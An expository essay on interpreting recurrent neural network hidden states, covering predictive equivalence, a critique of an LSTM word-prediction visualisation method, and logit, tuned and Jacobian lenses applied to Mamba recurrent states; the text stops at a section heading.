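# What a recurrent network's hidden state means when it is read as a whole

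## Recurrent networks, hidden states and the question of what a state means

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a series of measurements, one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its hidden state, a vector of numbers from the previous step, to produce the hidden state for the next step. Researchers began studying such networks seriously in the 1980s, and Jeffrey Elman published an influential simple version in 1990. By the mid-2010s, recurrent networks were the best systems available for machine translation.

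The hidden state of a trained network may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody chose what they stand for. One way to interpret them is to take each number, or unit, separately and look for a property of the sequence that it tracks. For instance, a unit might be high inside quotation marks and low outside them. The other way, a whole-state reading, is to give the entire vector a meaning. A rule that assigns a meaning to every hidden state is a semantics of the state. For example, the rule might map each state to the set of words likely to follow.

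### The update and the readout

In its general form an RNN consists of two functions:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

y_t = R(h_t)

At step t, a recurrent network receives the vector x_t, the next element of its input sequence, and updates its hidden state from h_{t-1} to h_t. The update function F is the same at every step. The readout function R turns the state into an output y_t. In a language model, a network that predicts text, y_t is a list of probabilities, one for each word that could come next. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues write the traditional update as h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), where W and U are matrices of learned weights and g is a smooth function that keeps every coordinate within fixed bounds.

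Earlier elements of the sequence affect step t only through h_{t-1}, because the update function F does not take them as inputs. So if two different histories bring the network to the same hidden state, it will respond identically to any sequence of inputs that follows.

The traditional update overwrites the whole vector at every step, and during training the error signal from distant steps tends to shrink to nothing on its way back. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory (LSTM) network in the 1990s to get round this. It has a second vector, the cell state c_t, which changes by addition:

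c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The sign ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. At each step, the network uses x_t and h_{t-1} to compute the candidate content c̃_t and three gates: the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. Where f_t is near 1 and i_t is near 0, a coordinate of the cell stays almost unchanged. The original LSTM had no forget gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard form with eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that its most critical parts were the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh in the second equation).

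An LSTM passes both its output state h_t and its cell state c_t to the next step, although the readout uses only h_t. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) therefore treats the pair as the recurrent state, with h_t as its fast part and c_t as its slow part. A reading of h_t alone can miss information that the network will use later, because an output gate near 0 can keep a coordinate of c_t out of h_t for many steps before opening.

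The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, does without the separate cell:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}))

In Chung and colleagues' equations, the update gate z_t sets how much of each coordinate the network replaces with the candidate h̃_t, and the reset gate r_t sets how much of the old state enters that candidate. The original paper swaps z_t and 1 − z_t, so a high update gate value there keeps more of the old state, which can confuse anyone comparing gate values between papers. A GRU exposes its full state at every step, so there is no other state to read besides h_t. Cho and colleagues gave one such vector a meaning by design when they ran a network of 1,000 units over a phrase and computed the phrase's representation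 from the final hidden state.

State-space models are a more recent family. In Mamba-2, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) present it in *Mamba-3*, the equations are

h_t = α_t h_{t-1} + γ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

For a single channel of input, x_t is one number and h_t, the recurrent state, is a vector of N numbers. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains, and γ_t sets the weight of the new input. The vector B_t spreads that input over the state's coordinates. The output y_t is a sum of those coordinates weighted by C_t (the raised T marks this sum). No squashing function is applied between h_{t-1} and h_t, so the update is linear in the previous state. All four coefficients depend on the current input. Because C_t does, the same state can produce different outputs depending on which word has just come in. A full layer runs many channels in parallel, so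 its state is a matrix.

### Two facts in two units

A small example shows why the choice between units and whole vectors matters. Suppose a network with two units has to keep two yes/no facts about a text: A, that a quotation is open, and B, that the subject of the sentence is plural. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose that training has arrived at the code

h = A(1, 1) + B(1, −1)

Four states are possible.

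| A | B | Hidden state | From unit 1 alone | From unit 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | neither fact holds | neither holds, or both do |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | exactly one holds, A or B | only A holds |
| 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | exactly one holds, A or B | only B holds |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | both facts hold | neither holds, or both do |

Unit 1 has the value h₁ = A + B, and unit 2 has the value h₂ = A − B. When h₁ is 1, one fact is true, but it could be either. When h₂ is 0, the facts are either both true or both false. Neither value alone always determines A or B, but together they always determine both, since A = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and B = (h₁ − h₂)/2.

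Unit 1 rises by one whenever a quotation opens, and by the same amount when the subject is plural. Someone who watched it over a large body of text would see the first pattern and might well label it the quotation unit. Editing the unit would mislead too. Setting unit 1 to zero in the state (1, 1), "quotation open, subject singular", gives (0, 1), which decodes to A = ½ and B = −½. These values don't match any combination of the two facts, so what the network did next would be a poor guide to what unit 1 normally contributes.

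The vector can still be divided into parts. h₁ + h₂ gives the position along one direction in state space, the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that direction carries fact A by itself. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, each unit would hold one fact. Researchers disagree about whether the axes of a trained network are special, a question that comes up again with number agreement.

The example proves that such codes can exist, but not how often training produces them. *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich, 2019) starts from the whole vector for a more practical reason. People who build RNNs write their equations in vectors, and raw activation values may offer them no insight without some interpretation of what the values mean. This is a sound reason to design a display around the whole vector, but it is not evidence about how networks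 store information.

### Past, future and world

If the vector has a meaning, it could be one of several kinds. For example, a network might read the hourly log of a heating system, with 1 if the boiler ran and 0 if it did not, and predict the next entry. After it reads 1, 1, 0, its state could mean something about the past (the boiler ran for two hours and stopped), about the future (the next entry is 0 with probability 0.8), or about the house (the rooms are warm).

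The evidence differs in each case. To test what the state holds about the past, a researcher can train a probe, a small model, to recover earlier inputs from the frozen network's state. The network's own readout supplies the forecast of the future. Evidence about the house requires a thermometer, because the log contains no temperatures.

These meanings can differ. A state may preserve some detail of the past that never affects a later output. It may also yield a bad forecast. If the boiler stays off only half the time after 1, 1, 0, then "0 with probability 0.8" correctly describes what the network predicts but not how the boiler behaves. Everything in the state comes from the inputs and the network's fixed weights, so the state can contain no more information about this particular house than the log does. If someone lights a fire in the living room and the boiler's pattern stays the same,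 the fire can't be detected from the state.

Sawatzky and colleagues defined the semantics of a hidden state by what comes after it, as a probability distribution over the task's outputs. They noted that the same method could also relate states to inputs, or to outputs at other time steps, depending on the purpose. That seems right, provided that anyone who offers a reading states which definition they used.

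### Predictive equivalence

The future-based meaning has an exact version. Let w = w₁w₂…w_n be any finite continuation of the text. To find the probability that a language model in state h gives to w, start with s₀ = h, feed in the words one at a time so that s_k = F(s_{k-1}, w_k), and multiply the probabilities that the readout gives along the way:

P(w | h) = p(w₁ | s₀) · p(w₂ | s₁) · … · p(w_n | s_{n-1})

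Two hidden states h and h′ are predictively equivalent if P(w | h) = P(w | h′) for every finite continuation w.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?*, give a broader definition that also covers networks that classify or answer rather than predict their own input. In their definition, a future test w is any experiment on the network with an outcome Y_w between 0 and 1. Two hidden states h and h′ are equivalent when the expected outcomes E[Y_w | h] and E[Y_w | h′] are equal for every test w. On this view, the meaning of a state is its equivalence class.

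The idea is older than its use on neural networks. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two histories in the same class exactly when every possible future has the same probability after either one, and they called these classes the "causal states" of the process. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) summarizes this as a motto, to make no distinctions that do not help in prediction.

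A network that tracks whether it has seen an odd or an even number of 1s illustrates the definition. Lahoti and colleagues describe an update that does this with two units by rotating the state half a turn for each 1 and leaving it unchanged for each 0. If the state starts at (1, 0), it moves to (−1, 0) after one 1 and returns to (1, 0) after a second. The readout can give "odd" when the first coordinate is negative and "even" otherwise. The histories 11, 0110 and 000 all end at (1, 0).

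If the network then reads a further string w containing an even number of 1s, it outputs "even" when started from state (1, 0) and "odd" when started from (−1, 0). If w contains an odd number of 1s, the outputs are swapped. The two states produce different outputs for every w, so they belong to different classes.

If we add a third unit that stores the last symbol read, and the readout ignores that unit, there are four possible vectors. The history 11 leads to (1, 0, 1) and the history 110 to (1, 0, 0). A probe would recover the last symbol from the third unit without error. But the next step overwrites that unit, and no output ever depends on it, so the two vectors are predictively equivalent. The four vectors therefore fall into two classes, "even so far" and "odd so far". A perfect probe result shows that the state contains information about the past. Testing whether the network uses that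 information requires an intervention, in which we edit the state and observe later behaviour.

The words "every continuation" in the definition are also necessary. If the network is changed so that it outputs a blank at each step, and outputs odd or even only when it reads an end marker, the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the same immediate output, a blank. A reading based on the next output alone would merge them, even though their outputs differ once the marker arrives.

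Predictive equivalence is easily confused with a looser relation, in which two pasts allow the same set of possible futures but may give them different probabilities. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can both produce any sequence of heads and tails, but with different probabilities. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) distinguishes the two relations: the states of a finite automaton group pasts with the same possible futures, while predictive equivalence also requires those futures to have the same probabilities.

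Real networks have continuous values and rounding errors, so two histories seldom produce exactly the same vector. The useful question is therefore which differences between vectors matter. Zhang and Xu illustrate this with a hand-built state of three coordinates, one holding a continuous memory and the other two only noise. When they shrank all three towards zero, the error in what the state implied about the future rose from 0.108 to 0.574. Removing only the noise coordinates did not increase the error.

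Parity is also an obstacle for some recurrent designs. In the Mamba-2 equation, α_t is always positive, so the update can shrink the old state but cannot flip its sign, as a 1 requires. A one-layer LSTM can solve the task. Mamba-3 adds rotations to the state-space update for this reason. On synthetic arithmetic tasks, Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 with rotations is near-perfect, while Mamba-2 does no better than random guessing.

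### All that the recurrence carries

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer, the design behind most large language models, has attention layers that store a record of every earlier word and look back over it. Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that because attention does not compress the context, it works well but takes a lot of computation. They add that a recurrent model takes less computation because its state has a fixed size, but the model can be only as good as what that state retains.

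Reading the whole hidden state is ambitious because the state is all that the recurrence carries of the past. A reading of the complete state is therefore a claim about everything from its input so far that the network can still use. Such a claim is easy to get wrong, which is a strength because the errors can be found. If the reading leaves out something that matters, some continuation of the input will make the network behave in a way the reading did not predict. A label on one unit is much harder to disprove, because almost anything could be happening in the other units.

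Transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language work by the time Mamba appeared in December 2023. Gu and Dao reported that their three-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size. Developers have since combined recurrent and attention layers in hybrid models. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that one such hybrid outperformed full attention under the same training recipe, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind that work, has scaled the design up. In its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, 69 of the text model's 93 layers are recurrent, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. However, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the coding model Mellum 2, found that every hybrid it benchmarked was slower on short inputs than an attention-only model.

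In a hybrid model, which combines recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent state is not the only source of information about earlier text. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes a case in which the recurrent state carries information about what the model needs to retrieve, and an attention layer then retrieves it from the earlier text. A complete reading of the recurrent state in such a model would show what is being looked for but could still miss what is retrieved.

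## A Penn Treebank language model read through the words it predicts

A simple way to interpret a whole vector is to translate it into a prediction of the next word. In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich did this for an LSTM language model they had trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text drawn largely from the Wall Street Journal. They wanted to help people who design or train networks see where information changes between input and output, and whether each part of the LSTM equations does what its designers expected.

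They also started from whole vectors because they wanted to compare vectors of different kinds. A value of 0.4 in the tenth coordinate of a gate is unrelated to a value of 0.4 in the tenth coordinate of the cell state, so comparing the raw numbers doesn't help. If each vector is turned into a list of probable words, a user can compare the two lists with each other and either one with the network's actual output.

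### Earlier tools that start from units

The best-known earlier tools began with single coordinates of the hidden state vector. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "hidden state" for one such coordinate. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool lists the coordinates that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase, and the user can also require them to be below it just before or after. It then searches the rest of the text for passages where many of the same coordinates are at or above the threshold.

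In a Penn Treebank model with 650 units, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, which varied in length and first word. This result depends on a set of units acting together. Single units with a clear meaning were rare in text, apart from some that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. They were easier to find in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where one unit would switch on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

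Strobelt and colleagues also tried starting from an overview of the whole state, but gave it up because projections and summary statistics revealed little in large datasets. This counts against some whole-state displays, but less against the later one, because a projection shows which points lie near each other without attaching a meaning to any of them.

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, described each unit by the words that change it most. For unit i and word w, their tool RNNVis averages the change h_{t,i} − h_{t-1,i} over every step t at which the network reads w. For an LSTM, it uses the cell state instead of h. The words with the largest average changes, up or down, describe the unit, and the tool groups related units and words. In one small LSTM, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with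 opposite signs.

They found that information was "highly distributed", meaning that a word generally changed almost every unit and a unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. The first finding is not very surprising. The weight matrices connect every input to every unit, so nearly all the units will change at least slightly at each step, whether or not the change matters later. The second finding is more of a problem for unit labels, because a short list of words may describe only part of what changes a unit. Neither finding rules out exceptions such as the quotation-tracking cells that Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had found in 2015.

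All three tools date from the years when LSTMs were a standard choice for language modelling, and the models they displayed were tiny by today's standards.

### A word distribution for every vector

Sawatzky and colleagues define the meaning of a vector with a function

G(γ, v) = a probability distribution over the output labels

where v is the vector and γ is its kind. In a language model the output labels are the words of the vocabulary. Each layer of their LSTM computes eight kinds of vector: the three gates, the candidate content, the output state, the cell state, and the two terms that add up to the cell state:

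l_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} (long-term memory)

s_t = i_t ⊙ c̃_t (short-term memory)

The long-term memory is what the forget gate lets through from the previous step, and the short-term memory is what the current step adds. Across the two layers, and counting the embedding (the vector that represents the current word), there are 17 kinds of vector.

For one of these, the output state of the second layer, the network already has a suitable function. Its own readout turns that vector into a distribution over the next word. Nothing in the network does the same for a forget gate or a cell state. The researchers therefore finished training the LSTM first, and then trained a separate linear classifier for each kind of vector. In standard notation, such a classifier is

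G(γ, v) = softmax(W_γ v + b_γ)

The matrix W_γ and the constants b_γ give each word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The classifier's only input is one vector. Sawatzky (2019), in a master's thesis on the same method, calls the classifier an "auxiliary model". It is a probe whose target is the next word. The reported experiment does not include other possible targets, such as inputs or outputs at other time steps.

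The display draws each distribution as a small bar chart of the most probable words, next to a rectangle coloured by part of speech, with green for nouns, purple for verbs and yellow for function words. To choose the colour, the program takes the most probable tenth of the vocabulary, adds up the probability for each colour and picks the one with the largest total. It mixes in white when that colour's lead is small. A vector that gives "said" a probability of 0.9 therefore gets much the same colour as one that spreads 0.9 over hundreds of verbs, and the user has to look at the bars to tell them apart.

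The paper has no user study, so we don't know whether any of this helps people understand a network. It offers one worked example and one test of accuracy, and describes both as preliminary. There is somewhat more evidence for the earlier tools. Ming and colleagues interviewed four experts who explored two sentiment models in RNNVis, and all four correctly guessed which model performed better. Strobelt's group released LSTMVis publicly and revised it in response to comments.

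### A closing quotation mark, then "she"

The worked example is the sentence "we stand in solidarity," she emphasized. The display compares the second layer's vectors at the closing quotation mark and at "she", which are the seventh and eighth elements, counting punctuation.

After the quotation mark, the network's output favours verbs and nouns, which is reasonable because a speaker or a verb of speaking usually comes next. The vectors inside the layer show a less clear preference. Some are pale purple or pale green, while the long-term memory l₇ and the cell state c₇ are yellowish, which indicates function words. Sawatzky and colleagues infer that the long-term memory dominated when the network formed the cell state, and that the output gate then removed the function-word prediction when the network computed h₇.

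After "she", most of the vectors indicate a verb. The exception is the long-term memory l₈, which is still a faded green, the color for nouns. The short-term memory s₈ indicates a verb, and so does the cell state c₈, which is the sum of l₈ and s₈. According to the paper, the short-term memory outweighed the long-term memory this time.

It's an appealing story, and one can see why somebody building LSTMs would want a tool that produces such stories. But the colours don't support it as well as they seem to. Although c₈ = l₈ + s₈, each of the three vectors has its own classifier with its own weights, so their word scores need not add up. A noun reading for l₈ and a verb reading for c₈ could differ partly because the two classifiers differ. There is an easy repair, which is to apply the cell state's weights W_c to all three vectors. Then

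W_c c₈ = W_c l₈ + W_c s₈

and the user can see how much each memory contributes to the score of each word.

Another difficulty is that the paper interprets the vector c₇ in two conflicting ways. Where c₇ appears in the display as the result of step seven, the paper describes it as yellow-based and says it indicates a function word, which the output gate has to remove. Where c₇ appears again as the starting point of step eight, the paper describes it as mainly white, with no dominant prediction. The researchers take this as a sign that a cell state must pass through the forget gate before it means anything. One pale yellow rectangle would fit both descriptions of the color, but it would not fit both conclusions.

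One could settle what the output gate did by holding it open at step seven and checking whether function words become more probable in the network's own output. The paper reports no such intervention, so its account of the gate's role remains a guess based on colours.

### The cell-state scores

The accuracy test measures how well each classifier predicts the next word in unseen text. The measure is perplexity, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, define for a text of N words as

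perplexity = P(w₁w₂…w_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16 = 4. The model does as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

The LSTM, with two layers of 300 units and a vocabulary of 14,787 words, reached a perplexity of 66.5. The classifier for the second layer's output state reached 70, the best of the 17. Sawatzky and colleagues' conclusion from this that their encodings accurately generalize the network's readout seems too generous. The readout is itself a classifier of this form, so a perfect training run would have recovered it and scored about 66.5. The score of 70 shows that the training procedure can come close to a known answer, but the other 16 classifiers have no known answer to compare with.

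Even an excellent classifier score would not show what the network does with the vector. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), for example, describes two systems whose states hold the same one bit of usable information about an outcome, yet one classifies without error and the other is wrong half the time.

Surprisingly, perplexity for the second layer's long-term memory and cell state was several orders of magnitude higher than for any other kind of vector. The researchers argue that a working method should produce such high scores here, because the meaning of these vectors at any one step is ambiguous. In their account, the vectors carry information across time and depend on other parts of the LSTM to affect the next word.

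Part of that argument is right. The output state is h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), and the classifier for the cell state does not receive the output gate o_t. Suppose one coordinate of the cell is 2, whose tanh is about 0.96. The readout receives 0.87 when the gate is 0.9 and 0.10 when the gate is 0.1. The classifier receives 2 in both cases and has to make the same prediction, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops a way to measure what one representation adds to a baseline, and the output gate would be a natural baseline here. But giving a linear classifier both vectors wouldn't be enough, because it cannot multiply gate values by cell values.

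Ambiguity has a ceiling, however. A classifier that learns nothing useful from a vector can ignore it and predict each word according to its overall frequency. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) builds this option into its definitions under the name "optional ignorance". For a family of predictors V, let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise, −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer Y, that any member can achieve when it sees X. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest it can achieve when it sees nothing. The usable information is

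I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

This can't be negative, because a predictor may ignore X. A linear classifier does this by setting every entry of W_γ to zero, and the constants b_γ can then encode the word frequencies. So the best classifier for a completely uninformative cell state should score about as well as word frequencies alone.

Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 on Wall Street Journal text for a model that uses only word frequencies, and 170 for one that also uses the previous word. Perplexities are strictly comparable only when the vocabularies are identical, so 962 is a rough guide for the Penn Treebank experiment. But a hundred times the best score of 70 is 7,000, which is far worse than 962. A thousand times is 70,000, which is worse than the 14,787 that would come from giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability.

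If the reported gap is roughly right, the two classifiers did much worse than if they had ignored their input. They must often have given the correct word a tiny probability, which indicates confident errors rather than ambiguity. The most likely explanation is a bad fit. Cell states change by addition and have no fixed bounds, so unusually large values can produce extreme scores. Overfitting may also have contributed, since each classifier has about 4.4 million weights (300 × 14,787) and only about 1.2 million training examples. Neither explanation is complete, because the classifier for the first layer's cell state did far better, even though that state is also unbounded and the classifier has just as many weights.

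The first layer also doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well. Its cell state, too, carries information across time behind an output gate that the classifier has no access to, and it is further from the final prediction. The researchers say the problem should be worst in the final layer, but don't explain why the difference should be so large. Rescaling the cell values, refitting the classifiers and adding a word-frequency baseline would answer much of this question.

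The defence also leaves no perplexity score that could count against the method, since it takes a low score to show that the encoding is accurate and a high one to show that the vector is ambiguous. The doubt extends to the worked example, where the most interesting inferences depend on l₇, c₇ and l₈, which all belong to the two kinds of vector whose classifiers fail.

The cell state can still hold readable information despite these results. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with than output states, and RNNVis formed its word groups from changes in the cell state. Their tool and RNNVis related the vector to words the network had already read, while the classifiers tried to predict the next word from it.

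### Same next word, different futures

Even a perfectly fitted classifier would merge states that differ only in their later outputs, such as those of the parity network that outputs blanks until an end marker arrives. Lan (2020), in *Predictive Representation Learning for Language Modeling*, points out that an LSTM must track information that is not directly relevant to the next word, such as features of later words.

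Reading a hidden state through the words it predicts can miss information the network uses later. Suppose a small language model has three units. Unit 1 is 1 when a noun is due. Unit 2 is 1 when a quotation is open and 0 otherwise. Unit 3 controls the choice of punctuation. The readout uses only units 1 and 3. When the network reads a noun, it sets unit 1 to 0. It also sets unit 3 to 1 if a quotation is open and to −1 if not.

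| Text so far | State | Next word | State after "solidarity" | Word after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " we stand in | (1, 1, 0) | solidarity 0.5, silence 0.5 | (0, 1, 1) | comma 0.9, full stop 0.1 |
| we stand in | (1, 0, 0) | solidarity 0.5, silence 0.5 | (0, 0, −1) | comma 0.1, full stop 0.9 |

The states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) give the same forecast for the next word, so their bar charts and rectangles would be identical. But the probability of "solidarity" followed by a full stop is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 from the first state and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from the second, so the two states are not predictively equivalent. They differ in whether a quotation is open, which a user would want to know. Vocabulary readings of newer recurrent models such as Mamba also miss such differences if they cover only the next word.

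The variant that predicts outputs at other time steps would help in this case, because a second classifier trained to predict the word after next could tell the two states apart. It would not help in every case. For example, "solidarity" might always lead to a comma and "silence" to a full stop from one state, with the pairing reversed from another. If both nouns are equally likely, both states give 0.5 to each noun at the next step and 0.5 to each punctuation mark at the step after. The separate predictions for the two positions are then identical, yet the probability of "solidarity" followed by a comma is 0.5 from the first state and 0 from the second.

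To catch this, a classifier would have to predict pairs of words, and a vocabulary of 14,787 words has about 219 million pairs. Feeding "solidarity" to the network and reading its next output takes far less computation. But that requires the complete recurrent state, which in this LSTM means the output and cell states of both layers, so it can't be done from a forget gate alone. The classifiers can put all 17 kinds of vector on one scale because they use each vector only to predict the next word.

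## Mamba language models: reading the recurrent state as words

Each classifier for the Penn Treebank model needed its own training and covered only the next word. Researchers who study newer language models usually use the model's own output layer instead to turn a vector into words. Since 2026 they have also had a method that counts words the model may output later. Applying it to a Mamba model takes some care because the model holds information in two places.

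### The residual stream and the recurrent state

A Mamba model is a stack of layers. At each token (a word or a piece of one) a vector called the residual stream passes up through the stack, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer also has its own recurrent state, which it carries from one token to the next with the kind of linear update already described. Write r for the residual stream, s for the recurrent state, ℓ for the layer and t for the position of the token:

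r_{ℓ+1,t} = r_{ℓ,t} + F_ℓ(r_{ℓ,t}, s_{ℓ,t})

F_ℓ stands for everything the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the residual vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

The residual stream starts afresh at each token. Apart from a short convolution that gives each layer access to the last few inputs, information about token 5 can reach token 20 only through the recurrent states. Papers on transformers often call the residual stream the "hidden state", but in a Mamba model, s corresponds to the hidden state in the RNN equations.

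### Three lenses

A lens turns a vector from the middle of the stack into a ranked list of words. The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the vector as if it had already reached the top:

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(r_ℓ))

This amounts to setting everything the later layers add to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable. For two transformers, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ for each layer:

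tuned lens = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues train the correction to match the model's final output distribution, not the actual next word, so the lens does not lower its loss by learning facts about the text that the model has not learned. Reusing W_U also keeps the lens small. For the 300-unit LSTM, such a correction would need about 90,000 weights per vector, compared with 4.4 million for each classifier. They found that training a new output matrix for each layer took longer and often ended with worse perplexity, which may partly explain the poor results for the LSTM's cell states.

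Matching the final output is a drawback, though, if the aim is to see intermediate steps. If a prompt asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, an interpreter would like to see "Italy" somewhere in the middle layers, but the tuned lens has learned to aim for the currency. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it tended to "skip ahead" in this way. Their alternative is the Jacobian lens:

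J_ℓ = E[∂r_{final,t′} / ∂r_{ℓ,t}], with t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ r_ℓ))

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and each entry here is the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes as one coordinate of r_ℓ changes. The average E is taken over 1,000 prompts, over positions t, and over positions t′ at or after t. A word that the model is disposed to output ten tokens from now can therefore rank highly. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. The method covers only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary.

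### From the residual stream to the state

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) were the first to apply such lenses to recurrent language models. They trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV, another recurrent design. As in transformers, perplexity fell steadily from layer to layer, and the tuned lens beat the logit lens throughout.

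All these lenses took the residual stream as their input. Paulo and colleagues used the recurrent state only for editing. In one demonstration, they subtracted an RWKV model's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French", and added half the difference to the state just before the model replied. The model then replied in French with a story about a dog. So the state can carry an instruction, but they left reading predictions from it to future work.

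Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, took this up with a Jacobian lens for the state:

J_full = E[∂Z / ∂s_{ℓ,t}]

Z is the sum of the final residual vectors over the positions in the text. A change in s_{ℓ,t} can reach Z by two routes: through the layer's output at the current token, and through the next state s_{ℓ,t+1}, which affects later outputs. If g_t is the derivative by both routes, q_t the derivative by the current output alone, and A_{t+1} the matrix that multiplies the old state in the next update, then

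g_t = q_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}

and one can compute every g_t by working back from the last token. J_full is the average of g_t. As a control, Wang and Reid also fitted a readout-only lens, J_read, which averages q_t. Content that a layer stores now but outputs only later can be missing from J_read, much as content behind a closed output gate is missing from an LSTM's output state.

Because a Jacobian lens averages over many texts, it can only detect content that pushes later outputs in a fairly consistent direction. For example, the parity network that turns its state half a turn for each 1 gives its answer only at an end marker. The derivative of that answer with respect to the present state is positive if an even number of 1s is still to come and negative if an odd number is. The positive and negative derivatives cancel over many texts, so the lens would detect nothing in the state, even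 though the whole answer depends on it.

### Six families of prompts

Wang and Reid fitted their lenses on 1,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, cutting each to 128 tokens. They used no concept labels. The models were a Mamba-1, a Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The test prompts came in six families, from arithmetic to typing errors. Each prompt had at least one known intermediate concept that was not the answer. For every concept, the researchers took its best rank in the word list at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts ranked k or better against the logarithm of k, for k from 1 to 100, and reported the area under the curve as a fraction of the maximum. A concept contributes 1 at rank 1, about 0.5 at rank 10, and nothing outside the top 100.

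These are the scores for Mamba-2. The joint readout applies the lens to the residual and state vectors, scales the results to equal length, and adds them. The permuted control shuffles the state's coordinates before applying the state lens.

| Family | Residual, logit | Residual, tuned | Residual, Jacobian | State, J_full | Joint | State, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
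| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state lens beats every residual lens on all six families, and the permuted scores show that this is not simply because the state has more numbers in it. The size of the advantage depends on which residual lens is used for comparison. On order of operations, the state lens scores 0.795 and one residual lens scores 0.460, but the tuned lens scores 0.666 on the same residual stream. More than half of the gap between 0.795 and 0.460 is therefore due to the choice of lens, not to the difference between the state and the residual stream.

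The joint readout needs a similar correction. When Wang and Reid added a shuffled state to the residual readout, the score rose on four of the six families, so some of the joint gain requires no information from the state. That part is small on order of operations, where the shuffled state raises the score from 0.460 to 0.515 and the real state raises it to 0.807. On poetry, however, the shuffled state gives 0.092 and the real one only 0.114. The multihop result is more convincing, because the shuffled state lowers the score to 0.431 while the real one raises it to 0.679.

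Results for the other models are broadly similar. A joint readout beat the residual Jacobian lens on all six families for Mamba-1 and on five of the six for each Mamba-3 model.

The lens reads only part of the information in the state. It maps the state into the 2,560 coordinates of the residual stream, fewer than the state has, so it must give some different states the same list of words. In practice it merges far more states than this requires, since at 28 of the 63 layers with a state lens, the fitted map had fewer than 16 independent directions by the researchers' numerical test.

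### "Seattle" and the eighty words

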